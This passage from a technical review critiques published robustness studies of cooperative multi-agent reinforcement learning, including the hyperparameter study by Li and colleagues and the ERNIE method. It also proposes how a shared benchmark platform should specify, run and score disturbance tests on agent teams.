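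The word "uncorrelated" in Li and colleagues' headings is therefore too strong, since the correlations in the tests are lower but not zero. Their narrower conclusion, that robustness in one test doesn't guarantee robustness in another, has better support from other experiments. They cite their earlier work on EIR-MAPPO, in which teams learned to handle hostile actions but remained vulnerable to false observations. Chen and colleagues also found, in RobustRLlib's single-agent tests, that what a method was designed to withstand didn't reliably predict its strengths.

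A more recent single-agent study had similar results. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish between changes to the starting states, observations, executed actions, transitions and rewards. They reviewed published benchmark results and trained three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) in a small grid world. The methods ranked differently depending on what had changed, and none was best in every case.

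Robustness to one disturbance sometimes carries over to another. Lee and colleagues trained StarCraft teams against an attack that breaks up coordination, then disabled one agent so that it stood still. In the recorded battles, the others reorganised, with damaged units falling back and healthier ones holding the front, and the team still won. On the map `MMM`, it won even when the disabled agent was its only healer. A few recorded battles can't establish how often this happens, but they are a reason to measure carry-over rather than assume it never occurs.

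### Hyperparameters

Li and colleagues used a two-way ANOVA, which separates the effects of two factors, and found that hyperparameters affected performance more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. The result depends on which options they compared. The three algorithms are related, and MAPPO and HAPPO are especially similar, while the hyperparameters included learning rates that differed by a factor of 100 and five activation functions. A wider choice of algorithms or a narrower range of settings might have reversed the result in some tasks.

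These results come from changing one setting while keeping the others fixed, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations, at least in the tasks tested. The table shows the main results. The t value compares the average difference with its uncertainty, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.

| Setting | What it does | Change from the default | Average effect |
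|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | Lets all agents use one network | Switched on | Worse, t(161) = 7.01 |
| Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) | Judges how much better an action was than expected by blending estimates over several steps | Switched off | Better, t(107) = 7.44 |
| PopArt | Rescales the critic's training targets as returns grow or shrink | Switched off | Better, t(107) = 4.84 |
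| Early stopping | Keeps the best saved version of a team instead of the last | Switched on | Better, t(161) = 6.16 |
| Critic learning rate | Sets how far each update moves the critic | Raised above the policy's rate | Better, t(161) = 10.02 |
| Leaky ReLU | Passes on a small part of negative signals in the network, which plain ReLU sets to zero | Replaced ReLU | Better, t(161) = 6.31 |

The 161 implies 162 pairs of results, which fits 18 tasks, three algorithms and three measures (undisturbed return, robustness and resilience). But the three measures come from the same trained teams, so they aren't independent, and the results look more certain than they are. The figure for parameter sharing is also odd, because HAPPO doesn't support sharing, so there should be only 108 pairs.

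Some of the explanations also conflict. To explain why parameter sharing hurts, Li and colleagues describe the traffic agents as heterogeneous and needing different strategies. In the appendix, they describe the same agents as homogeneous and report that sharing helps them. Their final advice to share parameters only among homogeneous agents is reasonable, but the study leaves unclear which agents those are. They also left out the one traffic task in which agents had different observation and action spaces.

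Because the results for sharing, GAE and PopArt go against common practice, they checked them with MAPPO on three familiar benchmarks. These are the average returns over five seeds:

| Task | Default | Sharing off | GAE off | PopArt off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, `3m` | 18.62 | 11.58 | 18.80 | 18.75 |
| SMAC, `2s3z` | 28.74 | 25.21 | 28.07 | 28.80 |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Ant | 12,256 | 17,261 | 8,253 | 8,716 |
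| Multi-Agent MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 19,273 | 28,280 | 6,629 | 8,876 |
| MPE, Speaker-Listener | −11.48 | −11.40 | −11.39 | −11.39 |
| MPE, Spread | −27.56 | −27.25 | −26.12 | −31.86 |

Sharing clearly helped in SMAC and hurt in Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Switching off GAE or PopArt seriously hurt performance in MuJoCo, the opposite of the result in the main study. Li and colleagues call the effect of both settings negligible or slightly negative in MPE, but the return in the Spread task fell by about 16% without PopArt. Without a measure of variation, it is hard to tell whether that drop is more than chance.

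Li and colleagues suspect that GAE works well when rewards are frequent and predictable, as in MuJoCo, and badly when they vary a lot, as with the robot hands. The rewards they compared in the two environments are consistent with this explanation. But these benchmark runs measured only undisturbed performance, so they don't show how any of the settings affects robustness in SMAC, MPE or MuJoCo.

In the main study, though, the settings did affect robustness, so two laboratories that both test MAPPO may get different scores only because they use different settings.

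### Choosing a team by its test score

At regular points in training, Li and colleagues measured undisturbed return, robustness and resilience, and kept the version of the team with the highest sum of the three. They call this early stopping, although the term usually means ending training when performance on separate data stops improving. They then compared the selected version's scores with those of the last version.

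The comparison favors the chosen version. If ten saved versions are equally good and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the one with the highest score will on average appear 7.7 points better than it is. Li and colleagues note that their rule guarantees a result no worse than the final version's. The t-test is therefore uninformative, because a difference that can never be negative will easily come out as significantly positive.

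The average gains from early stopping were 2.85% in undisturbed return, 13.62% in robustness and 2.48% in resilience. Some of the gain in robustness may be real, because robustness can keep changing after ordinary performance has levelled off. To find out how much, researchers could choose the version using some disturbances and seeds and test it on others. Testing it on new episodes with the same disturbances would remove the effect of lucky measurements, but they would still have chosen it for its performance against those disturbances.

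For each task, Li and colleagues looked for the combination of settings with the best total score. On average, these combinations improved undisturbed return by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. Because these are the best results found in a search, a team trained with the same settings on a new task could gain much less.

Percentages can also exaggerate gains. When comparing single settings, Li and colleagues divide the change in return by the gap between the default team and an untrained one. If an untrained team scores 10, the default 12 and the new team 16, the improvement is 200%, although 16 is only a third higher than 12. A small gap may help explain why changing a single setting could shift robustness by as much as 1,123% in one task. Li and colleagues capped the most extreme 5% of values to limit their effect.

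Settings that help on their own may not help together. Li and colleagues used a regression to check how much of each setting's separate gain carried over to the best combinations. Across all three measures, a higher critic learning rate and switching off PopArt had positive weights (0.78 and 2.05). Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE had negative weights (−0.24 and −0.57), so their separate gains didn't carry over. Accordingly, the advice at the end of the appendix keeps the higher critic learning rate and early stopping but omits Leaky ReLU and GAE, although the main text still recommends all four.

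### Do the settings help a robust method?

Li and colleagues also tried their settings on ERNIE, a training method designed to make teams robust. It comes from Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. The idea is that a small change in what an agent observes shouldn't cause a large change in what it does. For each agent $i$, ERNIE looks for the small change $\delta$ to the observation $o_i$ that alters the policy's output most:

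$$R_i(o_i) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi_i(o_i + \delta),\, \pi_i(o_i)\big)$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda \sum_i R_i$, where $\lambda$ sets how much steady behaviour counts. A warehouse robot trained this way shouldn't swerve because a distance reading is off by a centimetre. A second version applies the same idea to the estimated value of joint actions, so one agent's odd behaviour has less effect on the others.

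Bukharin and colleagues prove that steadier policies lose less. If the policy's action probabilities change by at most $L$ times the change in the observation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the disturbance can change the expected return by at most

$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is a weak guarantee for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns lie between −100 and 100, so the limit is informative only if $L\epsilon$ is below 0.01. ERNIE did better in experiments than this suggests. With four traffic lights, it kept rewards steadier than ordinary training did when car speeds, traffic flow or the road network changed, and when observations were noisy. In the particle tasks, it did at least as well as MADDPG at every noise level. M3DDPG, which is meant to protect against hostile actions, also gave some protection against noisy observations in those tasks, another case where robustness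 to one disturbance extended to a different one.

Using the settings found for ordinary teams raised ERNIE's undisturbed return by 89.43%, its robustness by 65.83% and its resilience by 82.96%. This is better evidence than the earlier gains, because Li and colleagues chose the settings before applying them to ERNIE. But the tasks and disturbances were the same as before, and ERNIE is only one robust method. The figures also compare ERNIE with itself under default settings, so they don't show how much it adds to an ordinary team that has been tuned equally well.

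### What the study leaves out

Li and colleagues didn't test QMIX-type methods, which most of the StarCraft attack experiments used. They explain that many of their tasks need continuous actions, which these methods don't handle. But the traffic tasks have discrete actions, so they could have tested QMIX on those. QMIX and VDN teams can be trained with ERNIE, as Lee and colleagues did in their Wolfpack experiments. It is still unknown whether the advice on hyperparameters holds for QMIX-type methods.

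All of the "real-world" environments are simulators. Policies trained for the hands and drones may transfer to physical robots, but this study didn't test that. The "real-world" label fits the traffic tasks least well, because the study omitted the one based on the streets of Monaco and the remaining traffic lights are on an artificial grid.

The 13 disturbances also don't include lost or delayed messages. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) tests delays, lost packets and reduced bandwidth in shared perception, navigation and area search tasks. It uses simple grid worlds and runs in under five minutes on one ordinary processor, so communication can be tested without much computing power. The simplicity helps isolate the effect of communication, but the results may not match those from detailed robot simulators.

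*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method that looks for starting positions from which agents fail to cooperate even without a disturbance. DisQ works with agents that estimate future reward, so it covers part of the family missing from the large study. If one agent estimates a return of 100 and its teammate estimates 20, their predictions of what will happen next probably differ, and DisQ selects that position for a full test. DisQ found more failures than random or genetic search alone in most configurations across four environments.

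In a Dec-POMDP, the agents may also disagree harmlessly because one sees a danger that its teammate can't. Gross and colleagues use DisQ only to choose positions and then run the episodes, so such a disagreement wastes a test but doesn't count as a failure. DisQ checks only the first state, so it misses problems that develop later in an episode.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full study by Li and colleagues, and the resources it requires make a full replication unlikely. A smaller one could still answer many of the open questions if it used the same budget for disturbing one agent as for disturbing all of them, and selected teams using different disturbances from those in the final test.

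Despite these weaknesses, the evidence is strong enough to rule out using one disturbance as a substitute for the rest. Disturbances of the same kind tend to give related results, so a laboratory with limited computing time that has already tested noisy observations will probably learn more from disturbing actions or changing the physics than from testing a second kind of observation noise.

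## What a shared platform must specify about algorithms, environments and disturbances

Testing one disturbance can't replace testing the others, so a platform has to run many disturbances on many teams, including teams its developers have never seen. The software must query every team the same way, environments must offer the same functions, and a written specification must state exactly what each disturbance does. Released code meets some of these requirements. The features marked "new" below are proposals, and none of the tools described so far seems to have them.

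### Querying any team

RoAd-RL, designed by Mohan and colleagues, has a simple interface for single agents. A policy's `act(obs)` function returns an action. An attack's `apply(obs, policy, ctx)` function returns an altered observation, where `ctx` contains the budget, the time step and the random seed. For gradient attacks, a policy also supplies `forward(obs)` and `loss(obs)`.

A tester could call `apply` once for each member of a team of five, but this would cause several problems:

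- The call doesn't identify the agent or show what its teammates observe. The Misalign attack, which makes agents' observations disagree, needs several observations at once.
- If all five calls receive the same `ctx`, an attack that draws its noise from the seed will give every agent identical noise. Robots that average five distance readings can reduce independent errors of 0.1 to about 0.045, but identical errors stay at 0.1.
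- A gradient attack may query the policy ten times before it settles on a change. If the policy object stores a recurrent memory, each query may advance that memory as if another time step had passed.
- The function returns only an observation, so it can't drop a message or override an action.

The Agent class in the software by Li and colleagues avoids some of these problems, because one call to `perform()` returns action probabilities for the whole team. But the platform then can't check that each agent uses only its own observations. A team could pass a test with a broken sensor by secretly pooling everybody's readings. It is safer to query agents one at a time, as in this pseudocode (new):

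```
# supplied with the team
start(agent, seed) -> memory
act(agent, obs, inbox, mask, memory) -> dist, outbox, memory

# one time step, run by the platform
obs, mask = env.observe()
obs = disturb("observation", obs, view)
for i in env.agents:
    dist[i], outbox[i], memory[i] = act(
        i, obs[i], inbox[i], mask[i], memory[i])
    action[i] = sample(dist[i], rng[i])
action = disturb("action", action, view)
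inbox = disturb("message", deliver(outbox), view)
env.step(action)
```

The function `disturb` receives the values of all agents at once, so it can coordinate changes to several victims. The `view` contains only what the attacker is allowed to know. `act` takes the agent's memory as an input and returns it as an output, so an attacker can experiment on a copy without affecting the real agent. Each agent has its own random number generator, `rng[i]`.

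Teams that don't communicate leave `inbox` and `outbox` empty. If messages are sent as part of actions and observations instead, the environment must label those entries so that a tester can disturb them separately (new).

The action mask, which lists the currently legal actions, needs its own place, separate from the observation. According to PettingZoo's *AEC API*, the documentation of its turn-based interface, PettingZoo's board games store the mask inside the observation, while games adapted from another library, OpenSpiel, store it in a separate dictionary. Code that adds noise to the whole observation could therefore corrupt the mask in the first group but not in the second.

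A SMAC agent can attack only enemies within range, so an intact action mask can reveal that an enemy is close even if an attacker has falsified the distance in the agent's observations. A specification should state whether the mask stays accurate when observations are falsified (new).

Two further functions are optional. One returns gradients, which white-box attacks need, and the other returns the team's estimates of future reward, which attacks such as Wolfpack need. If either function is missing, the platform should record the tests that depend on it as "not run" rather than as passed. The platform should also record which agents share a network.

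### What environments have to provide

PettingZoo is a good starting point because it already has one interface for simultaneous play and another for taking turns. In *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) counted 669 installable packages that depended on Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, but only five multi-agent learning libraries with large user bases.

A platform needs both a simultaneous and a turn-based interface. In the simultaneous interface, `step` takes a dictionary with one action per agent and returns dictionaries of observations and rewards. In the turn-based interface, `step` takes one agent's action and then passes control to the next agent. Without the turn-based interface, a turn-based game would need dummy actions for every agent waiting its turn.

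| Requirement | Why a robustness test needs it | PettingZoo |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous and turn-based play | Warehouse robots move together, while Hanabi players take turns | Yes, two interfaces |
| Agents that leave mid-episode | StarCraft units die | Yes, `agents` lists those present and `possible_agents` lists everyone |
| Unequal observations and actions | Li and colleagues left out the Monaco traffic task because its agents differ | Yes, separate spaces for each agent |
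| Shared and separate rewards | Opponents have different goals | Yes, one reward per agent |
| Changeable physics | Tests of wet floors or heavier parcels | Not in the standard interface; RRLS and Li and colleagues' software have it |
| Restart from a saved state | Resilience tests start where a disturbance ended | Not in the standard interface |

Turn-based play makes the timing of disturbances ambiguous. In a five-player game, a three-step delay could mean three individual turns, which is less than one round, or three turns of the same player. Counting steps in each agent's own turns would remove the ambiguity (new).

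When agents can leave, the specification must define what happens if a victim dies. The disturbance could end or move to a survivor, and moving it gives the attacker more opportunities. The specification should identify victims from `possible_agents`, since that list stays the same throughout.

Simultaneous play can also hide bugs. Terry and colleagues describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who try to enter the same square. Code usually processes agents one after another, so Alice may always win because she comes first in the list. A tester who disturbs each agent in turn might conclude that Alice matters more to the team, when the agents differ only in their place in the list. The platform should randomise the order in which it resolves such conflicts, or repeat some tests with the order reversed (new).

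Every test record should state the exact version of the environment, because small differences in code can change results a lot. In *pursuit*, a popular task, eight agents try to surround 30 randomly moving targets. The original code let the targets move again before it checked for captures, so a target could escape after the agents had surrounded it. Terry and colleagues switched the order of two lines, and the expected reward of trained policies rose by up to 22%. Two laboratories using different versions could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in robustness.

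The largest gap is the lack of a way to restart an environment from a saved state. PettingZoo's interface for simultaneous actions, documented in *Parallel API*, has a `state()` function that returns a global view of the environment, but no function that loads such a view back. A resilience test needs `save()` and `restore()` functions, which would be new for a general interface. The saved file must include the state of the random number generator, the clock, the list of active agents, and any pending messages or delayed actions.

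Some simulators, possibly including full commercial games such as StarCraft, can't restore an arbitrary state. If such a simulator is deterministic, the platform can instead replay the disturbed episode with the same seed and switch the disturbance off at the right moment. Either way, it should also save the agents' memories. Running each resilience test once with the saved memories and once with empty ones would measure any lasting effect of false readings, which Li and colleagues' test leaves out (new).

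### Choosing tasks

A platform with a few well-chosen tasks is more useful than one with a hundred that don't test what they seem to. Since agents can win some SMAC battles by following a fixed timetable of actions, the platform's designers have to show that each task requires agents to use their observations and rely on one another. For similar reasons, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) calls for new environments in which agents' behaviour depends on what they observe and success requires memory-based reasoning about other agents.

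Tessera and colleagues released code for checking tasks in this way. Besides comparing teams with and without memory, it measures coordination over time by estimating

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I\big(\tau^i_{t-1};\, A^j_t \,\big|\, \tau^j_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\tau^i_{t-1}$ is agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, $A^j_t$ is agent $j$'s next action, and $T$ is the episode length. The quantity $I$ measures how much $i$'s history reveals about $j$'s action beyond what $j$'s own history reveals.

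In Speaker-Listener, one agent knows the goal but can't move, and must guide the other with a message of three numbers. This task had the highest value of the three MPE tasks examined in detail. Memory raised the average return by 14.84 in Speaker-Listener, but by only 2.50 in Simple Spread.

Another of their measures also conditions on $j$'s current observation. If agents act independently, each on its own history, the true value of this measure is zero, because $j$'s history and current observation already contain everything its policy uses. A positive estimate must then come from a shortened history or estimation error, so this measure is a poor basis for admitting tasks. Even the measure in the formula can be positive merely because both agents react to the same event.

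Direct interventions are easier to interpret. A tester could record several episodes of a trained team, then run a new one in which each agent receives observations from a recorded episode instead of live ones. If the return barely falls, that team doesn't need live observations for the task. Replacing only the parts of the observations that describe teammates or contain their messages would show whether the agents react to one another.

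A platform could require each swap to remove at least half of the performance gap between a trained team and a random one. The threshold is arbitrary, but anyone can check it. Tasks should also leave room for performance to fall, run fast enough for many episodes, and support restarts.

Six tasks could cover most of the requirements:

| Candidate | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A SMACv2 battle | Deaths, different unit types, random starts |
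| Speaker-Listener | Messages that the team needs |
| Voltage control with 38 agents | A large team and real power-grid data |
| Monaco traffic lights | Unequal observations and actions |
| Hanabi | Turns, and conventions that outsiders may not share |
| The runner and blocker contest | Opposed rewards |

The platform should include each of these environments only if it passes the checks that apply to it. *Remembering the Markov Property* lists Hanabi among the benchmarks where agents without memory did at least as well as agents with it, or where trained agents depended too little on observations or history.

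### Specifying a disturbance

The seven fields that Chen and colleagues use in RobustRLlib (source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, schedule and seed) still apply to a team, but a team test needs six more:

| New field | Possible entries | Evidence that it matters | Existing support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim set | One Stalker; agents 2 and 4; everyone | A second victim greatly increased RTCA's damage | Li and colleagues: one or all; Gu and colleagues: some or all |
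| Selection rule | Fixed; random in each episode; attacker's choice at each step | In c-MBA's experiments, switching victims at random usually did less damage than attacking the best fixed ones | Built into individual attacks |
| Attacker's knowledge | Nothing; observations; networks; full state | Misalign needs observations and usually did more damage than Hadamard, which needs none | Built into individual attacks |
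| Coordination among victims | Independent; identical; chosen jointly | Independent errors average out and identical ones don't | Built into individual attacks |
| Budget division | Limit per victim; team total; both | Equal limits per agent give different totals | New as a separate field |
| Other agents' adaptation | None; memory only; continued learning | Scores go out of date while a team is learning | New as a separate field |

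The coordination field matters even without an attacker. Fog affects all cameras similarly, while dirt affects each lens separately, but a paper could describe either as "camera noise of 0.1".

Budget division is the easiest of these fields to get wrong. Li and colleagues use a budget of 0.1 when they disturb all agents and 0.2 when they disturb one, and describe the second as large. For a team of five with equally many inputs each, which test is larger depends on how the tester adds up the budgets:

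| Way of adding up | 0.1 on each of five agents | 0.2 on one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any agent | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum over agents | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.22 | 0.2 |

The comparison also changes with team size. For disturbed actions, the budget is the probability that an agent's action is disturbed at a given step. In the voltage task with six agents, the test on all agents disturbs an average of 0.6 actions per step, three times as many as the test on one agent. In the task with 38 agents, it disturbs an average of 3.8, 19 times as many as the test on one agent.

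To separate the effect of more victims from that of a larger total, a tester can run three conditions (new): one victim at 0.1, five victims at 0.1 each, and five victims at 0.02 each. The first and second have the same limit per victim, and the first and third have the same total. A specification should state both limits. In symbols, if $\epsilon_i$ is the budget used on agent $i$ and $V$ is the victim set,

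$$\epsilon_i \le \epsilon_{\max} \ \text{ for each } i \in V, \qquad \sum_{i \in V} \epsilon_i \le B$$

For attacks that override actions, $B$ can be measured in overridden actions, summed over all agents in an episode. Wolfpack's four-step attack on `8m` would then count as up to ten actions instead of four steps.

**Messages.** *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of teams of language-model agents, lists faults that would also be useful for testing robots with learned policies. A message may fail to arrive, arrive incomplete or altered, repeat an old message, or miss its deadline. The study injected these faults into 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair. It left out faults in the first message that assigns the task, because they can prevent the agents from starting to work together.

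The specification should also define what input a receiver gets when no message arrives. If the software fills the gap with zeros, and zero normally means "aisle clear", a broken link gives the receiver a false report that the aisle is clear.

**Delays.** RobustRLlib can delay a single agent's observations or actions and vary how often the agent acts. In a team, each agent $i$ needs its own delays, $\delta_i$ for observations and $\kappa_i$ for actions (new):

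$$\tilde{o}_{i,t} = o_{i,\,t-\delta_i}, \qquad \tilde{a}_{i,t} = a_{i,\,t-\kappa_i}$$

At the start of an episode there is no earlier action to execute, so the specification has to name a default, such as standing still.

**Replaced agents.** In place of a magnitude, the record should identify the new partner's exact saved policy and state how its developers trained it.

**Corrupted training.** Gu and colleagues let users disturb an agent during both training and testing, which they call "in-training", or only during testing. A complete record therefore needs one specification for training and one for the test, either of which may be empty (new). Corrupted rewards belong in the training specification.

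### One time step in a StarCraft battle

Suppose a tester wants to attack a QMIX team on the SMAC map `2s3z`. The team has two Stalkers, S1 and S2, and three Zealots, Z1 to Z3. It first has to pass the swapped-observation check, because MAPPO teams can win on this map with a fixed timetable. A complete specification could look like this:

```
task              SMAC, map 2s3z, exact software versions
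team              saved QMIX team, one shared network
training          no disturbance
source            observation
factor            distance to the nearest enemy
mode              adversarial, found with gradients
magnitude         at most 0.2 per victim
budget division   at most 0.3 in total per step, split freely
victim set        one Stalker and one Zealot
selection rule    random pair, drawn at the start of each episode
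knowledge         victims' network, observations and memories
coordination      one attacker chooses both changes
other agents      networks frozen, memories keep updating
resampling rule   new changes at every active step
schedule          10 steps off, then 10 steps on, repeated
masks             true
dead victims      no replacement
seed              7
```

SMAC divides distances by the sight range, so they lie between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, step 14 might go as follows:

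1. The environment returns observations and masks for four agents, because Z3 died two steps earlier.
2. The platform checks the schedule. The attack is active from step 11 to step 20, and both victims in this episode, S1 and Z2, are alive.
3. The attacker receives the observations of S1 and Z2 and copies of their memories. S1's nearest enemy is at 0.60, and its network values attacking at 4.1 and moving back at 3.9. If the distance reads 0.80, these values become 3.6 and 3.8, so moving back is now the better choice. This uses 0.2 of the budget. The attacker spends the remaining 0.1 on Z2, changing a distance from 0.35 to 0.45, but Z2's choice stays the same.
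4. The platform confirms that neither change exceeds 0.2 and that together they don't exceed 0.3.
5. It queries the four living agents. S2 and Z1 receive their true observations. S1 moves back, although its mask still allows it to attack the enemy.
6. The environment carries out the four actions and returns the team's reward.
7. The platform stores the true and false distances, the chosen actions, and the action that S1 would have chosen without the attack.

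The attack stops at step 21, but the ten false distances may still affect S1's memory, so this is a natural point to start a resilience test.

A typical short description of this test would be "a gradient attack of 0.2 on two agents". This doesn't specify which of the ten possible pairs is attacked, whether the total budget is 0.3 or 0.4, whether one attacker controls both changes, or whether the attack ever pauses.

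### One platform or a shared reporting format

Developers may tune their teams of agents to a fixed set of tests, and a common code base may shut out methods that don't fit its interface. Both problems have already arisen in image classification. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks classifiers by the share of images they still classify correctly under attack. In its main test on one standard dataset, an attacker can change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

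RobustBench runs the same package, AutoAttack, on every classifier. AutoAttack consists of four attacks, one of them black-box, and each attack tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed. It needs no tuning for individual classifiers. Using the same package makes results comparable, but it also lets developers design their classifiers to withstand those particular attacks.

Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning for when AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. They also invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular defence, and they publish the lowest known accuracy next to the standard one. For the top classifier in an early version of the ranking, the additional attack lowered accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

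The gaps are likely to be larger on a platform for teams, as the KataGo experiments showed. The platform should therefore train a new attacker against every submitted team as well as run its standard attacks. It could also keep some disturbances secret, such as a combination of delay and victim set. Outsiders cannot check results from secret tests, so the organisers should publish the tests after a fixed period and replace them.

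Attacks can also be overtuned. Before RobustBench, researchers usually tried new attacks on the same two well-known classifiers, and Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks had become too specialised. RobustBench now offers more than 80 classifiers for download. A similar collection of frozen teams would let researchers compare attacks on identical victims, which the StarCraft papers didn't do.

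The worry about unusual methods is more serious. RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradients are generally zero, because gradient attacks then fail even if the classifier is fragile;
- those that use randomness, because their answers vary and their gradients are noisy;
- those that solve an optimisation problem for every input, because attacks on them are very slow or need special designs.

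Croce and colleagues preferred reliable results to a ranking open to everyone, and planned to relax the rules once better tests existed. The same rules would be much more harmful in multi-agent learning because they would exclude MAPPO, which normally samples its actions at random, and programs such as KataGo, which search before every move. Random actions are also less of a problem here, because a random policy has a well-defined expected return, which a tester can estimate with enough episodes.

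A shared platform would do better to accept any team that can respond to `act` calls and list the attacks it couldn't run on that team. But a team with many untested attacks shouldn't rank above one tested against all of them, or developers would have a reason to withhold gradients.

The alternative is to share a reporting format and let each laboratory use its own code. This accommodates unusual methods and takes less work to maintain. RobustML tried something similar for image classifiers by collecting developers' claims together with outside evaluations. It ran no standard attack, so it depended on volunteers to test each claim. Croce and colleagues call it valuable but say evaluations came in too rarely to keep it up to date.

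Shared code can also entrench a poor choice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard perturbation budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all the altered images. This is a good reason to test several budgets, but it doesn't prove that a detector would solve the problem, since an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it. A fair test would treat the detector as part of the team and let the attacker adapt to both the detector and the agents.

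The most practical arrangement is probably a specification file like the one for `2s3z` and a platform that can run it, because neither a format nor code is enough alone. RobustML had a format but too few tests, while Li and colleagues released their code but left the budget for a single victim unclear. A laboratory with an unusual method could write its own software for the same file. If two independent programs then gave clearly different results for the same frozen team, at least one would have a bug, or the file would be missing a field.

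## How a platform should score, compare and pay for its tests

Two labs that run the same specification file on the same frozen team should get similar returns, but they can compute very different scores from them. They also have to decide how many teams to train, how many episodes to run and how much computing time to give the attackers.

### Scores across budgets

Let $J_0$ be a team's return without a disturbance and $J_u$ its return under disturbance $u$. The simplest score is the relative loss:

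$$L = \frac{J_0 - J_u}{J_0}$$

A warehouse team that delivers 20 parcels without disturbance and 17 with noisy sensors has a relative loss $L$ of 15%. The formula fails when returns are negative. If every reward is a penalty and the return falls from −10 to −40, $L$ is −3, which looks like an improvement. Dividing by a poor baseline also produced the misleading PPO score in RoAd-RL.

RobustRLlib's normalised score, written $S(J)$ here, avoids both problems because its two reference returns, or anchors, are the same for every agent. For teams, the lower anchor could be the return of a random team and the upper anchor the return of a published reference team. The loss is then $S(J_0) - S(J_u)$ points. Some of Chen and colleagues' upper anchors are harder to reach than others. In one task the anchor is the highest possible reward, while in moon landing it is 136.9, the return of an ordinary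 trained policy. Mohan and colleagues' SAC agent, trained on an older version of that task, reached a return of 286, which would score about 142. A platform should therefore publish the reference teams along with the anchors.

The area under the return–budget curve summarises several budgets at once:

$$A = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max} J_0} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} J(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

In an invented example, a team earns 20, 17, 11 and 4 at budgets of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Straight lines between the points give an area of

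$$0.05 \cdot \tfrac{20+17}{2} + 0.05 \cdot \tfrac{17+11}{2} + 0.10 \cdot \tfrac{11+4}{2} = 2.375$$

An unaffected team would have an area of $20 \times 0.20 = 4$, so the score is about 0.59. If the tester had stopped at a budget of 0.10, the same team would have scored 0.81. The specification must therefore fix the range of budgets. Where returns can be negative, the tester should use $S(J)$ for the curve and divide the area by $100\,\epsilon_{\max}$.

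The attack budget must also be measured the same way for every team. RoAd-RL limits the change to each input separately for agents with discrete actions, but limits the length of the whole change for agents with continuous actions. On the highway task, which has 25 inputs, a budget of 0.05 therefore allows a change of length up to 0.25 for discrete-action agents but only 0.05 for continuous-action agents. The DQN and SAC scores on that task come from attacks with different size limits.

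### Worst cases and recovery

For a set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible victim sets, the worst-case score is

$$W = \min_{V \in \mathcal{V}} J(\pi, V)$$

Suppose a team of five agents normally scores 20. A tester attacks each agent in turn, and the team scores 18, 18, 17, 18 and 4. The average is 15, which looks like a moderate loss. The worst case is 4, and it shows which agent the team can't do without.

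The lowest of many noisy measurements is usually too low. If all 175 victim sets of a ten-agent team did equal damage, the lowest measured score would fall about 2.7 standard errors below the true value on average. The tester should rerun the worst set on new episodes and report the second result.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the minimum. It is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of the results. With $N$ results sorted from lowest to highest, and $\alpha N$ a whole number,

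$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{k=1}^{\alpha N} J_{(k)}$$

In the example with five victims, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$ is the average of the two worst results, 4 and 17, which is 10.5. A report has to state whether it calculates CVaR over episodes, victim sets or attackers, because each gives a different value.

Which agent ranks first can depend on the choice of score. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested five single agents against 432 learned attackers. The agent with the best mean and median scores failed catastrophically against some of the attackers. In another comparison, on a simulated two-legged walker, one training method had the better CVaR up to $\alpha = 0.02$, and a different method had the better CVaR above that.

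Recovery needs a comparison with what was still possible. Let $s_u$ be the state that the disturbance left behind and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference team. The shortfall is

$$D = J(\pi_{\text{ref}} \mid s_u) - J(\pi \mid s_u)$$

The three warehouse robots from the first example delivered 17 parcels after the noise stopped. If the reference team delivers 18 from the same positions, the robots nearly matched it, but if it delivers 20, they fell three parcels short. In tasks that run continuously, such as traffic control, a tester can also report the number of steps until the reward returns to 90% of its normal level and stays there. That measure makes little sense in a StarCraft battle, where dead units don't come back.

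### What the team return leaves out

A return or win rate can hide a lot of damage. In the state test by Guo and colleagues, the MAPPO team on `2s3z` still won about two thirds of its battles, but it lost an average of 3.34 of its five agents per battle, up from 0.84 without the attack. If each agent were an expensive drone, the fourfold rise in losses would matter more than the win rate.

Simulated robots have the same problem. Chen and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk, and the two policies with the highest returns kept it upright to the end in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions.

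Some attacks aim at safety directly. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures an attack by the average safety cost it causes per episode. With a budget of 0.04, falsifying one agent's observations raised this cost more when the attack also selected which harmful action to induce. As the cost rose, the other agents changed their actions more from step to step, which suggests they were trying to compensate. If they succeed in protecting the return, a test that records only the return will miss the attack.

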